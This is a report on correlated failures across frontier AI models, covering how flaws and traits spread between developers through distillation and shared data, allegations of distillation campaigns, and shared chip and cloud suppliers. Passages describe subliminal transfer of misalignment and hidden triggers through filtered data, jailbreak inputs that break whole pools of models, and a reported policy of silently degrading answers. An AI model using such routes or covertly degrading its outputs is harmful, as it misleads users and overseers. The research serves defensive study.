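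These results come from a market with a single asset, whose true value the researchers set themselves, and with simplified rules for how orders move the price. Real traders learn from their losses, and some would have profited by trading against the majority. The false commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the failure may have come from following instructions more than from poor judgement. Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields would show the same pattern.

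### Forecasts that err in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation for forecasts of real events. He asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 for something that didn't happen has an error of 0.7.

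The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models may have known some of the answers from their training data, so Spiro also calculated the correlation without the 27 percent of questions that all three answered correctly and with extreme confidence. It barely changed (0.78). With a correlation of 0.77, the three models count as 1.2 independent ones under the averaging formula, and Spiro describes them as a single oracle with some noise.

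Spiro's correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up even if the forecasters have nothing in common. For example, suppose two people who know nothing independently write down random probabilities for events that happen half the time. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any Spiro found. He compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier work, and the comparison is fair only if that work defined errors in the same way and used similar questions.

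His other results are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would still give probabilities that were 11 points too high on average. The human forecasters on Metaculus did much better on the same questions, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Many of the models' errors were therefore avoidable, although the human forecasters had the advantage of revising their forecasts as news came in.

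Spiro infers that the models picked up the bias from human writing, because on questions settled before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covers only five topics, so the evidence is only suggestive. If he is right, models from different developers can share a bias because they are trained on the same public text, even if no developer distils another's models.

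### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Spiro's correlation is hard to interpret because there is no good baseline for how much independent models should agree. Jo and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole field. Two of them have worked on the other side of the argument, Raghavan as co-author of the 2021 theorem and Nikhil Garg as co-author of the study with Kim.

The measures that Kim's and Goel's groups used allow for how good each model is overall but treat all questions as equally hard. They therefore do not separate mistakes that two models share because a question is hard from mistakes they share because the models are alike. A teacher looking for cheating needs to know how hard each question is for the same reason. If two pupils both fail the hardest question in an exam, nobody suspects copying, but somebody might if they both fail an easy question that everyone else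 got right.

Jo and colleagues added difficulty by using item response theory, a method that test designers have used for decades. It takes a table of who got which question right and estimates an ability for each test taker, along with two numbers for each question: how easy it is, and how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. In the simplest version,

chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

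where θ is the test taker's ability, a is how sharply the question separates people, d is how easy it is, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a model with an ability of 1. On a question with a = 1 and d = 0, its chance of being right is 84 percent. On a harder question with a = 1 and d = −2, it is 16 percent. If two such models both miss the harder question, that is roughly what the method predicts. If they keep missing the same easy questions, they have something in common beyond ability and difficulty.

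The researchers applied this to data from two leaderboards, HELM (72 models and 14,042 questions) and one from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (451 models and 11,994 questions). Most models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies, until the researchers accounted for question difficulty. The correlations then shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

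A second experiment shows that the method can hide real similarity between models, so the first result doesn't prove that the earlier studies mistook hard questions for shared flaws. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlation between them almost disappeared. The method classed the questions that forests get wrong as hard, because the analysis included no other kinds of model that could answer them. As the researchers added other types of model, the similarity among the forests appeared. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and then added other developers' models.

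Very similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, which can make those questions look like the hardest in a test. Their similarity is therefore difficult to detect without comparing them with a different set of models.

A more elaborate baseline does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, it assigns each model the result it got on each question, which leaves no agreement to count as similarity. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal.

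Jo and colleagues reach a different verdict on each leaderboard. The Hugging Face models form two clusters, which correspond to who made the models and how, not to subjects such as mathematics or reading. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, which includes well-known proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, they can't tell whether the models are independent after accounting for difficulty, or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. Unfortunately, this leaves the question open for the proprietary lines, which matter most for protection at the frontier.

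Correlated errors can be dangerous even when the correlation disappears after adjusting for difficulty. If a hospital receives two wrong answers, the harm is no smaller because the question was hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, the two programs fail independently once difficulty is taken into account, but they still fail together far more often than their individual failure rates suggest.

The adjustment helps in choosing a remedy. If two models fail together because they learned from the same faulty documents, different data should help. If they fail together because the problem is hard for every model of this kind, a model from another similar developer adds little, and the hospital needs a different kind of check, such as a doctor.

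### When variety only changes who loses

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture against several objections, mostly in the context of hiring. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others have argued that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rates badly will be shut out of work everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be out of work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though using different algorithms changes which ten. Even when employers share an algorithm, a person whom the first employer turns down may well be next on the list and get the second job.

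They accept that variety would get more people hired if each employer took everyone who scored above a fixed mark, because each candidate would have many separate chances to reach it. But they point out that this in effect assumes that variety creates jobs.

The argument works for hiring but not for failures of AI models, because the number of models that fail on a given day is not fixed. If one model gives a hospital a wrong diagnosis, another does not have to give a right one. Each model handles the case or fails regardless of what the others do, which is much more like hiring everyone who scores above a fixed mark.

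A weaker version of the argument does carry over. Suppose five hospitals each rely on a model that fails one day in a hundred. Over a hundred days, they will have five failures on average, whether they share one model or use five independent ones. But all five hospitals will fail together on one day in a hundred if they share a model, and on only one day in ten billion if their models are independent. Spreading out the failures helps a great deal if patients can go to another hospital when theirs fails. However, variety also raises the chance that at least one hospital fails on a given day from 1 percent to 4.9 percent, so it makes things worse if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

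Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study what happens when several lenders or employers train their models on the same data and there is no limit on how many applicants each can accept. They show that if a small group of people is missing from the data, every model may reject its members. Training more models on the same data does not help, because the data contain no evidence about the group. If the group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out entirely, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7 percent chance. In general, only more data solves the problem, though training again on the same data can help when failures come from randomness in training. Frontier developers use far larger datasets, but if they all collect them from the same public web, anything missing from the web may be missing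 from all of their models.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a variety of algorithms brings more information to a decision. They agree that it does, as long as the varied algorithms are as accurate as the single one would be. They respond that everybody could instead use a combination of all the algorithms, which would perform at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical. For frontier AI, this would also lose some of the protection that diversity provides, because somebody would still have to keep the separate models running and whoever operates the combination would become a new single point of failure.

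They also point out that bias may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. The same could be true of defects in AI models. If everyone used one model, more people would examine it, and one repair would fix the problem everywhere. This is an advantage of having fewer lines, but it only helps with defects that somebody finds before they do serious damage.

### What an audit of correlation would have to measure

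Ross and colleagues call for audits that test a population of models together, in addition to the usual tests of one model at a time. They compare this to how financial regulators watch risks across all banks as well as inside each one.

Such an audit would first need to count how often all the models fail on the same input, which Cohen and colleagues call the conjunctive error. Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this. Suppose three models each fail on 30 of 1,000 questions, and any two of them fail together on 10. Those 10 questions might be the same for every pair, in which case all three models fail on them. Or each pair might fail on a different 10, in which case the third model is always right when the other two fail. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

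The auditor should also record whether the wrong answers match. When all the models are wrong, a user who compares their answers will notice a problem if the answers differ, but will become more confident in the wrong answer if they match.

Jo and colleagues showed that the choice of models and questions affects the result. They recommend a varied set of both, and baselines that the analyst can justify from a theory of how models behave. If the result changes from one reasonable baseline to another, the analyst should try to find out why, as Jo and colleagues did with the Hugging Face clusters. An audit of only the three or four leading developers would be especially likely to miss what their models have in common. Including other kinds of models and human experts would be better, even if nobody would use them as substitutes, because their answers show which questions are hard only for frontier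 models. The questions should also be new, so that no model has seen the answers in training.

An auditor would have to run about 30,000 independent tests without seeing a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that all the models fail together on fewer than one input in 10,000. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those tested. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so the auditor should also try attacks and false documents that work on one developer's model on all the others. A test with ordinary questions would have missed the false market commentary, for example.

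If errors become more alike as models improve, an audit of one generation may understate how often models in the next generation make the same mistakes, so auditors would have to repeat the tests after major releases.

Testing models' answers can show that two models make the same mistakes, but not why. To find the cause, an auditor would need to know what data each developer used, which model it started from and which models' outputs it trained on. Ross and colleagues mention requiring developers to disclose where their models come from as one possible way to reduce correlation. Disclosure would also help auditors tell whether a shared mistake came from a difficult question or from a flaw that one developer's model inherited from another's.

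## How do flaws pass from one developer's models to another's?

A flaw can reach another developer's models by six routes: reused weights, distillation, model-written web text, documents that both developers collect, published methods, and staff who change employers. Reused weights transfer nearly everything in the original model, while a new employee may bring little more than an opinion. The routes also leave different evidence, so some inherited flaws are easy to trace to their source and others are almost impossible to trace.

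### Reused weights and copied answers

A company that builds on another developer's open weights usually changes them only slightly, so flaws from pretraining can survive, including any hidden trigger planted in the model. If both sets of weights are public, an investigator can tell whether one model was built from the other by comparing them number by number, because models trained separately from different random starts won't match. If the newer model is available only as a paid service, the investigator must rely on weaker evidence, such as both models giving the same odd answers to rare questions.

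Distillation passes on the teacher model's behaviour, including its wrong answers, but not its parameters. The student model may not learn the teacher's caution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another lab distils Claude without permission. It also claims that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both claims, but if they are right, a student can inherit its teacher's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

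The teacher's developer has the best chance of detecting distillation, because it receives the requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes how very large numbers of repetitive requests about a few skills exposed some campaigns. One reseller's network allegedly controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in ordinary requests to avoid detection. An outsider sees only the student's answers. A student that calls itself by the teacher's name may have been distilled from it, but it could also have picked up the name from chat logs on the web.

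### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the teacher's answers for errors does not always stop a flaw from passing to the student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy showed the same preference. Misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful answers, was also passed on this way. Traits passed through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

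A simplified example shows why a shared base matters. Suppose a model's output for an input x is θ·x, where θ is its list of parameters. The teacher and student start with the same θ, and the teacher then gains the trait when d is added to its parameters. One training step on the teacher's answer to x changes the student's parameters by η(d·x)x, where η is the step size. The part of this change along d is proportional to (d·x)², which is never negative. Training on any input therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it unchanged, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

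If the two models start from parameters that differ by g, the movement towards the trait is proportional to (d·x)² + (d·x)(g·x). The second term can be negative, and it often outweighs the first because g is usually much larger than d. Real networks are more complex, but Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for them under certain conditions.

Later experiments support the condition, with exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass in either direction between a Qwen model and a model from OLMo, an open research family. In four of the six tests, the student named the target animal less often than before. In the other two, it named the animal 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points more often.

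*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy and then had it answer unrelated questions. A copy of the original Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control.

Two other experiments did find transfer between families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

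Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied one shared property at a time in small models. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference rose above that of every control student, and measured the rise in those runs:

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
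|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting values, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting values | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The largest rise between two models that shared neither starting values nor data order was 61 points, so the effect can be strong in a particular pair even if it is typically weak. The gap was also narrower within the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting values and training documents.

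Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A reviewer who read such data line by line would find nothing wrong with it, but comparing its number frequencies with those of an unmodified model might reveal the trait.

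Most distillation uses ordinary text, where it seems to matter less whether the two models share a base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a preference passed between model families through filtered prose. Hidden traits probably still pass most strongly between models built on the same open weights. Two start-ups that both build on Qwen and train on each other's outputs would be more exposed than a developer that distils Claude into its own base model.

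### How distillation changes a whole pool of models

If several models learn from the same teacher, one malicious input may work on more of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured this by finding the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, then dividing it by the number of models in the pool. In a pool of six, the score is 1/6 if a single input breaks every model and 1 if each model needs its own input, so a low score means the models share weaknesses.

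The researchers tested two pools of open models, all smaller than frontier models. One pool had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama. The researchers trained each pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. This table gives the average number of inputs needed to break every model in the pool, over 100 harmful requests:

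| Pool | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Most of the decline came after the first teacher in the pool of eight and after the second teacher in the pool of six, so neither teacher was consistently worse. All the counts are upper estimates because the search might have missed a smaller set of inputs that would also work.

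Each model becoming weaker individually may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it. In a third pool of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent, while the pool's score for breaking 85 percent of its members fell by 15.0 percent. The evidence from handwritten digits is clearer. After 20 varied classifiers trained on one teacher's labels, it took substantially fewer attacks to fool most of them, although each remained about as hard to fool as before.

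The language experiment compared each pool after training with the same pool before training. Adding a comparison pool in which every model had a different teacher would show how much of the decline came from sharing a teacher and how much from the extra training.

### Shared documents, methods and people

Developers can also pick up flaws from another company's models unintentionally. People publish articles, code and answers that a model wrote, and the next crawl of the web collects them, so an invented citation or a false claim can enter another developer's pretraining data. Each such document is a tiny part of that data, so this route should be weaker than deliberate distillation, except for claims that appear on many pages. The best evidence for this route comes from dates. If a false claim first appeared in one model's answers, and other models repeat it only if they were trained on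 later data, it probably spread through the web.

Two developers can collect the same false, biased or poisoned documents when they crawl the web, so their models can share a flaw that neither inherited from the other. An investigator who suspects a common document can look for it in public crawls, even when the developers keep their own datasets secret. The investigator can also check older models, because a flaw that appears in models released before the supposed teacher model can't have come only from that teacher.

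Flaws can spread through published methods. Suppose a popular paper describes a way of scoring answers that accidentally rewards confident guesses. Every developer that adopts this method will train models to guess confidently, even if each uses its own data and code. Technical reports sometimes name the methods a developer used. To test whether a method is at fault, researchers can train two small models on the same data, one with the method and one without, and see whether only the first has the flaw.

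Staff who move between developers take with them unpublished techniques and views on which risks matter and which tests are enough. This could leave two companies with the same gap in their safety checks. Employment records and author lists show who moved, but rarely which decisions they influenced. Similar choices at two companies are also weak evidence of that influence, because programmers at two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without working together.

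### Accusations between developers

DeepSeek openly published the versions of Qwen and Llama that it had distilled from R1. Most other cases between frontier developers are allegations. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in 2025, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

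In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also describes distillation in general as a legitimate method that frontier labs routinely use on their own models.

The alleged numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. (The June and September figures for Alibaba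 overlap in time and should not be added together.)

That month the FBI and two other American agencies had also accused six Chinese developers of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

In one of the September allegations, Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says it counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, and it accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice. If this is true, some customers who used Kimi to check Claude's work were getting a second answer from Claude, and an outage at Anthropic could also have disrupted service for those who relied on Kimi as a backup.

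NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which faced a similar accusation, did not respond. China's Commerce Ministry had already said there was "no factual or legal basis" for American accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covers Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by the time of the article. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. In September, Anthropic added SenseTime to its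 list too.

Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models, so it is well placed to know whether these exchanges happened. But outsiders can't check its records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It has a less direct view of what those companies did with the answers, so nobody outside them can say how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude.

A separate accusation by the White House looks weaker. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, the White House claimed that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's more advanced model, to make Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable. In that case, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to distil Fable but gave up because its defences were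 too strong, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6.

### How six names can become fewer lines

Suppose a bank wants protection against defects and buys access to six models with different owners: Claude, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM and Cognition's SWE-2.1. Cognition reportedly built SWE-2.1 on an open-weight base from Moonshot, which also makes Kimi. If Kimi uses the same base and the other four developers did their own pretraining, the six models have only five separate bases.

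Next, the bank asks which models learned from another model's answers. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM all trained partly on Claude's answers. SWE-2.1 may have been influenced in the same way through Moonshot's base model. In the worst case, the bank has only one development line for defects in Claude's answers. If the allegations are false, it still has five.

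Inheritance is usually partial, so the truth may lie in between. Suppose each of the four developers' models picks up a given flaw from Claude with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, and SWE-2.1 has the flaw whenever Kimi does. The chance that the flaw stays confined to Claude is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, and the chance that it reaches all six models is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. On average, 2.5 of the six have it. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but at that rate the bank could gain a lot from its other five models and still find most of Claude's flaws in at least one of them.

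The count also depends on where a flaw begins. A flaw from Qwen's own pretraining might affect only Qwen, but one in Moonshot's base model would probably affect both Kimi and SWE-2.1.

### Remedies and what they cost

The bank could make these calculations more reliably if developers disclosed their base model, any teacher models, and their main sources of data. The base model is the easiest to disclose, because developers know which one they used, and anyone can check the claim if the weights are public. Teacher models and data are harder, because a full list would reveal trade secrets and might amount to an admission that the developer broke another company's terms. Developers could reduce the risk to their trade secrets by filing the list confidentially with an auditor, but it might still amount to an admission.

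Some developers may not know where all their training data came from. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover vendors as well.

A developer can try to stop distillation itself by banning suspicious accounts and hiding its model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures are hard to sustain. By Anthropic's account, when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had hidden.

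The limits can also hurt honest users. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. An affected researcher could not have known that the answers were worse than usual. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

Konwinski's larger objection is that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make the decision. He argues that a few private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, so a newcomer that can't learn from the leaders' models may never catch up. Anthropic itself objects that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. This supports part of Konwinski's argument, because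 it means that blocking distillation protects incumbents.

Whether a limit helps the field avoid a single point of failure depends on what the blocked developers do next. If they train their own models and stay near the frontier, their models will have fewer of the leader's defects. If they fall behind, the field loses development lines that shared some of the leader's flaws but could have kept running if it went bankrupt. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded publicly and privately, with enough computing power for scientists to work at the frontier outside the leading companies. He concedes its budget would not match those of the largest labs.

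Training from scratch is the most complete way to separate a new model from its parent. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, new starting values and a new data order cut the typical transfer of a preference from 35.3 points to 0.8. But training from scratch does not remove weaknesses that come from the data or the method. For example, the digit classifiers that differed only in their random starts were among the easiest to fool with the same inputs. A developer that wanted an independent model would also have to choose different documents and screen out text written by other models. One way to screen it out is to use only pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the model would then know nothing more recent.

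A cheaper option for developers that already do their own pretraining is to keep other companies' models out of post-training and reward answers that pass an automatic test, such as checking a mathematical result or running the code. For tasks with no such test, they would have to pay people to write and grade answers, which is slower and more expensive than asking a competitor's model.

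## Which shared suppliers could stop several developers at once?

A developer that trains every model from scratch still buys most of what it needs from other companies, including processors, memory, electricity, training examples from paid experts, and safety tests from outside firms. If two developers use the same supplier, its failure can stop both, even if their models have nothing in common.

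### Finding the smallest set of failures

Reliability engineers look for such suppliers by listing what each part of a system needs and which of those needs have a substitute. They then look for sets of failures that would together stop the whole system. Such a set is a minimal cut set if preventing any one of the failures would keep the system running.

Suppose three lines all use chips from one factory, F. The first line can run on cloud X or Y, the second only on Y, and the third on X or Z. Losing F eventually stops all three. If F keeps working, all three stop only if X, Y and Z all fail, because any one of these clouds can run at least one line. The minimal cut sets are therefore {F} and {X, Y, Z}.

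If factory F has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year and each of the three clouds has a 5 percent chance, all independently, the risk of losing every line is about 0.01 + 0.05³, or 1.01 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the factory. In the beta-factor model, the factory's failure would be the common cause, and adding more lines would not remove it.

A fourth line with its own cloud but the same factory would lower the risk of losing all the lines only to 1.00 percent. If the fourth line also had its own factory, with the same 1 percent risk, it would stop in 5.95 percent of years, and the risk of losing all four lines would be about 0.06 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but a developer with separate suppliers can add far more protection than another customer of the same suppliers.

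### What the main developers depend on

This table lists the main suppliers that developers had announced by the end of 2025, unless it gives another date. The last column covers a group of failed safety tests in 2026, described below.

| Developer | Processors | Chip factories | Data centres | In the Irregular incidents (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Nvidia | TSMC | Amazon, Google, Microsoft (October 2026) | Yes |
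| OpenAI | Nvidia, with AMD and Broadcom chips on order | TSMC | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Yes |
| Google | Its own | TSMC | Its own | Yes |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD | TSMC | Mostly its own | Yes |
| xAI | Nvidia | TSMC | Mostly its own | Not named |
| Mistral | Nvidia | TSMC | Mostly rented | Not named |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia, some Huawei | TSMC, SMIC | Its own | Not named |
| Alibaba | Nvidia, its own | TSMC, Chinese factories | Its own | Not named |

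Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips, mostly in Taiwan, for all four of the competing processor designers in the second column: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. A developer that moves from Nvidia's processors to Google's changes its designer, its software and usually its cloud, but still depends on TSMC.

TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this. Each processor also needs stacks of fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

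For new chips outside China, TSMC is a cut set by itself, and so is ASML over a longer period. The three memory makers together form a cut set, but losing only the largest would still cause a severe shortage because the other two could not quickly make up the difference. Cut-set analysis treats each supplier as either working or lost, so it can miss partial failures like this.

In its stock-market prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic names its reliance on TSMC as a significant vulnerability and lists natural disasters, tension with China, power cuts and trade restrictions as possible causes of an interruption, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that efforts to make advanced chips outside Taiwan are at an early stage, according to Newsbeast's Greek-language report, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί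 τους επενδυτές*.

### How separate are the Chinese lines?

Chinese developers come closest to having a second supply chain. Huawei designs AI processors called Ascend, and SMIC, based in Shanghai, manufactures most of them. SMIC could keep operating if TSMC's factories closed.

Chinese AI developers share some suppliers with developers elsewhere. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which TSMC made. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, many of them from ASML. This is slower and spoils more chips. If ASML closed, SMIC could keep using the machines it owns, but it would eventually run short of spare parts.

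China's computing capacity is also much smaller than that of the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the research institute Epoch AI to put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. It counts capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022. In October 2025, the United States had 1,079,000 of these units, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Such counts miss clusters that their owners keep secret.

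If every American data centre stopped, Chinese development lines would still have computing capacity equal to about a fifth of what was lost. That might be enough to preserve the skills and models needed to rebuild, but not to serve all the American developers' customers. Even a line with its own chips may have learned flaws from an American model through distillation, as Anthropic's allegations suggest.

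Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to build a frontier line together. They point to five planned European "gigafactories", data centres that would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. A European line that used these centres would bring new owners and governments into frontier AI development, but it would still depend on TSMC if the centres bought Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes.

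### How long each failure takes to bite

If TSMC's factories closed tomorrow, the chips already installed in data centres would keep running, so no hospital would lose its model that week. But developers would lose the supply of new processors they need to grow.

Suppose a developer normally doubles its computing capacity every year, and 5 percent of its chips fail each year. After one year without new chips, it has 95 percent of its original capacity, but less than half of what it expected to have. After two years, it has 90 percent of the original and 23 percent of what it expected. It could go on serving its existing customers, perhaps by training fewer new models, but would struggle to take on many more. (The growth and failure rates are assumptions.)

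A cloud outage affects users within minutes. This table gives rough estimates for other suppliers, based on how developers use what they sell:

| What fails | Time until developers notice | Effect on models already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or web-traffic service | Minutes | They go offline |
| Electricity at one site | Seconds without backup, hours or days with generators | They go offline at that site |
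| A poisoned software library | Hours after installation | Attackers may steal keys or disrupt service |
| An outside tester | Days or weeks | None, but new releases may wait |
| A data vendor | Weeks | None, but post-training slows |
| A chip or memory factory | Weeks or months, once chips in transit run out | A slow shortage of capacity |
| The maker of lithography machines | Months or years | None at first, then the same slow shortage |

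The length of the closure matters as much as its cause. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment working again within a day. A war or blockade could last far longer. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and has kept less than two weeks' supply of natural gas.

A developer can keep a development line running after losing a site if it has enough spare capacity elsewhere. Although Anthropic has three cloud suppliers, it warns in its prospectus, according to Newsbeast, that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss of a large one. The three clouds are therefore only partial substitutes for one another.

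### Outages and breaches so far

On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database disrupted AWS data centres in Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services relied on the database, so the disruption spread to them, and it lasted about 15 hours. Perplexity, an AI search company, went offline. Google's models run in Google's own data centres, so customers with access to them had a backup that did not depend on AWS.

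Four weeks later, on 18 November, many users lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's data centres had not failed. An oversized configuration file had crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that filters and routes web traffic. A list of dependencies that covered only chips and cloud providers would have missed Cloudflare.

LiteLLM, a free software library, lets a program call many developers' models through one interface. Customers use it partly so that they can switch to another developer if one's service fails. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions that stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. A customer that installed one could have lost its keys to several developers' models at once.

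The same attack reached Mercor, a contractor that hires specialists to write and grade training examples for several frontier developers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor afterwards. A breach at such a contractor can expose several developers' training methods at once and slow their post-training while they look for another supplier, but it does not stop any model.

Office software can be a shared weakness too. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, through flaws in third-party software. OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack, so a similar flaw could give an attacker access to both companies' internal discussions.

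### The Irregular incidents

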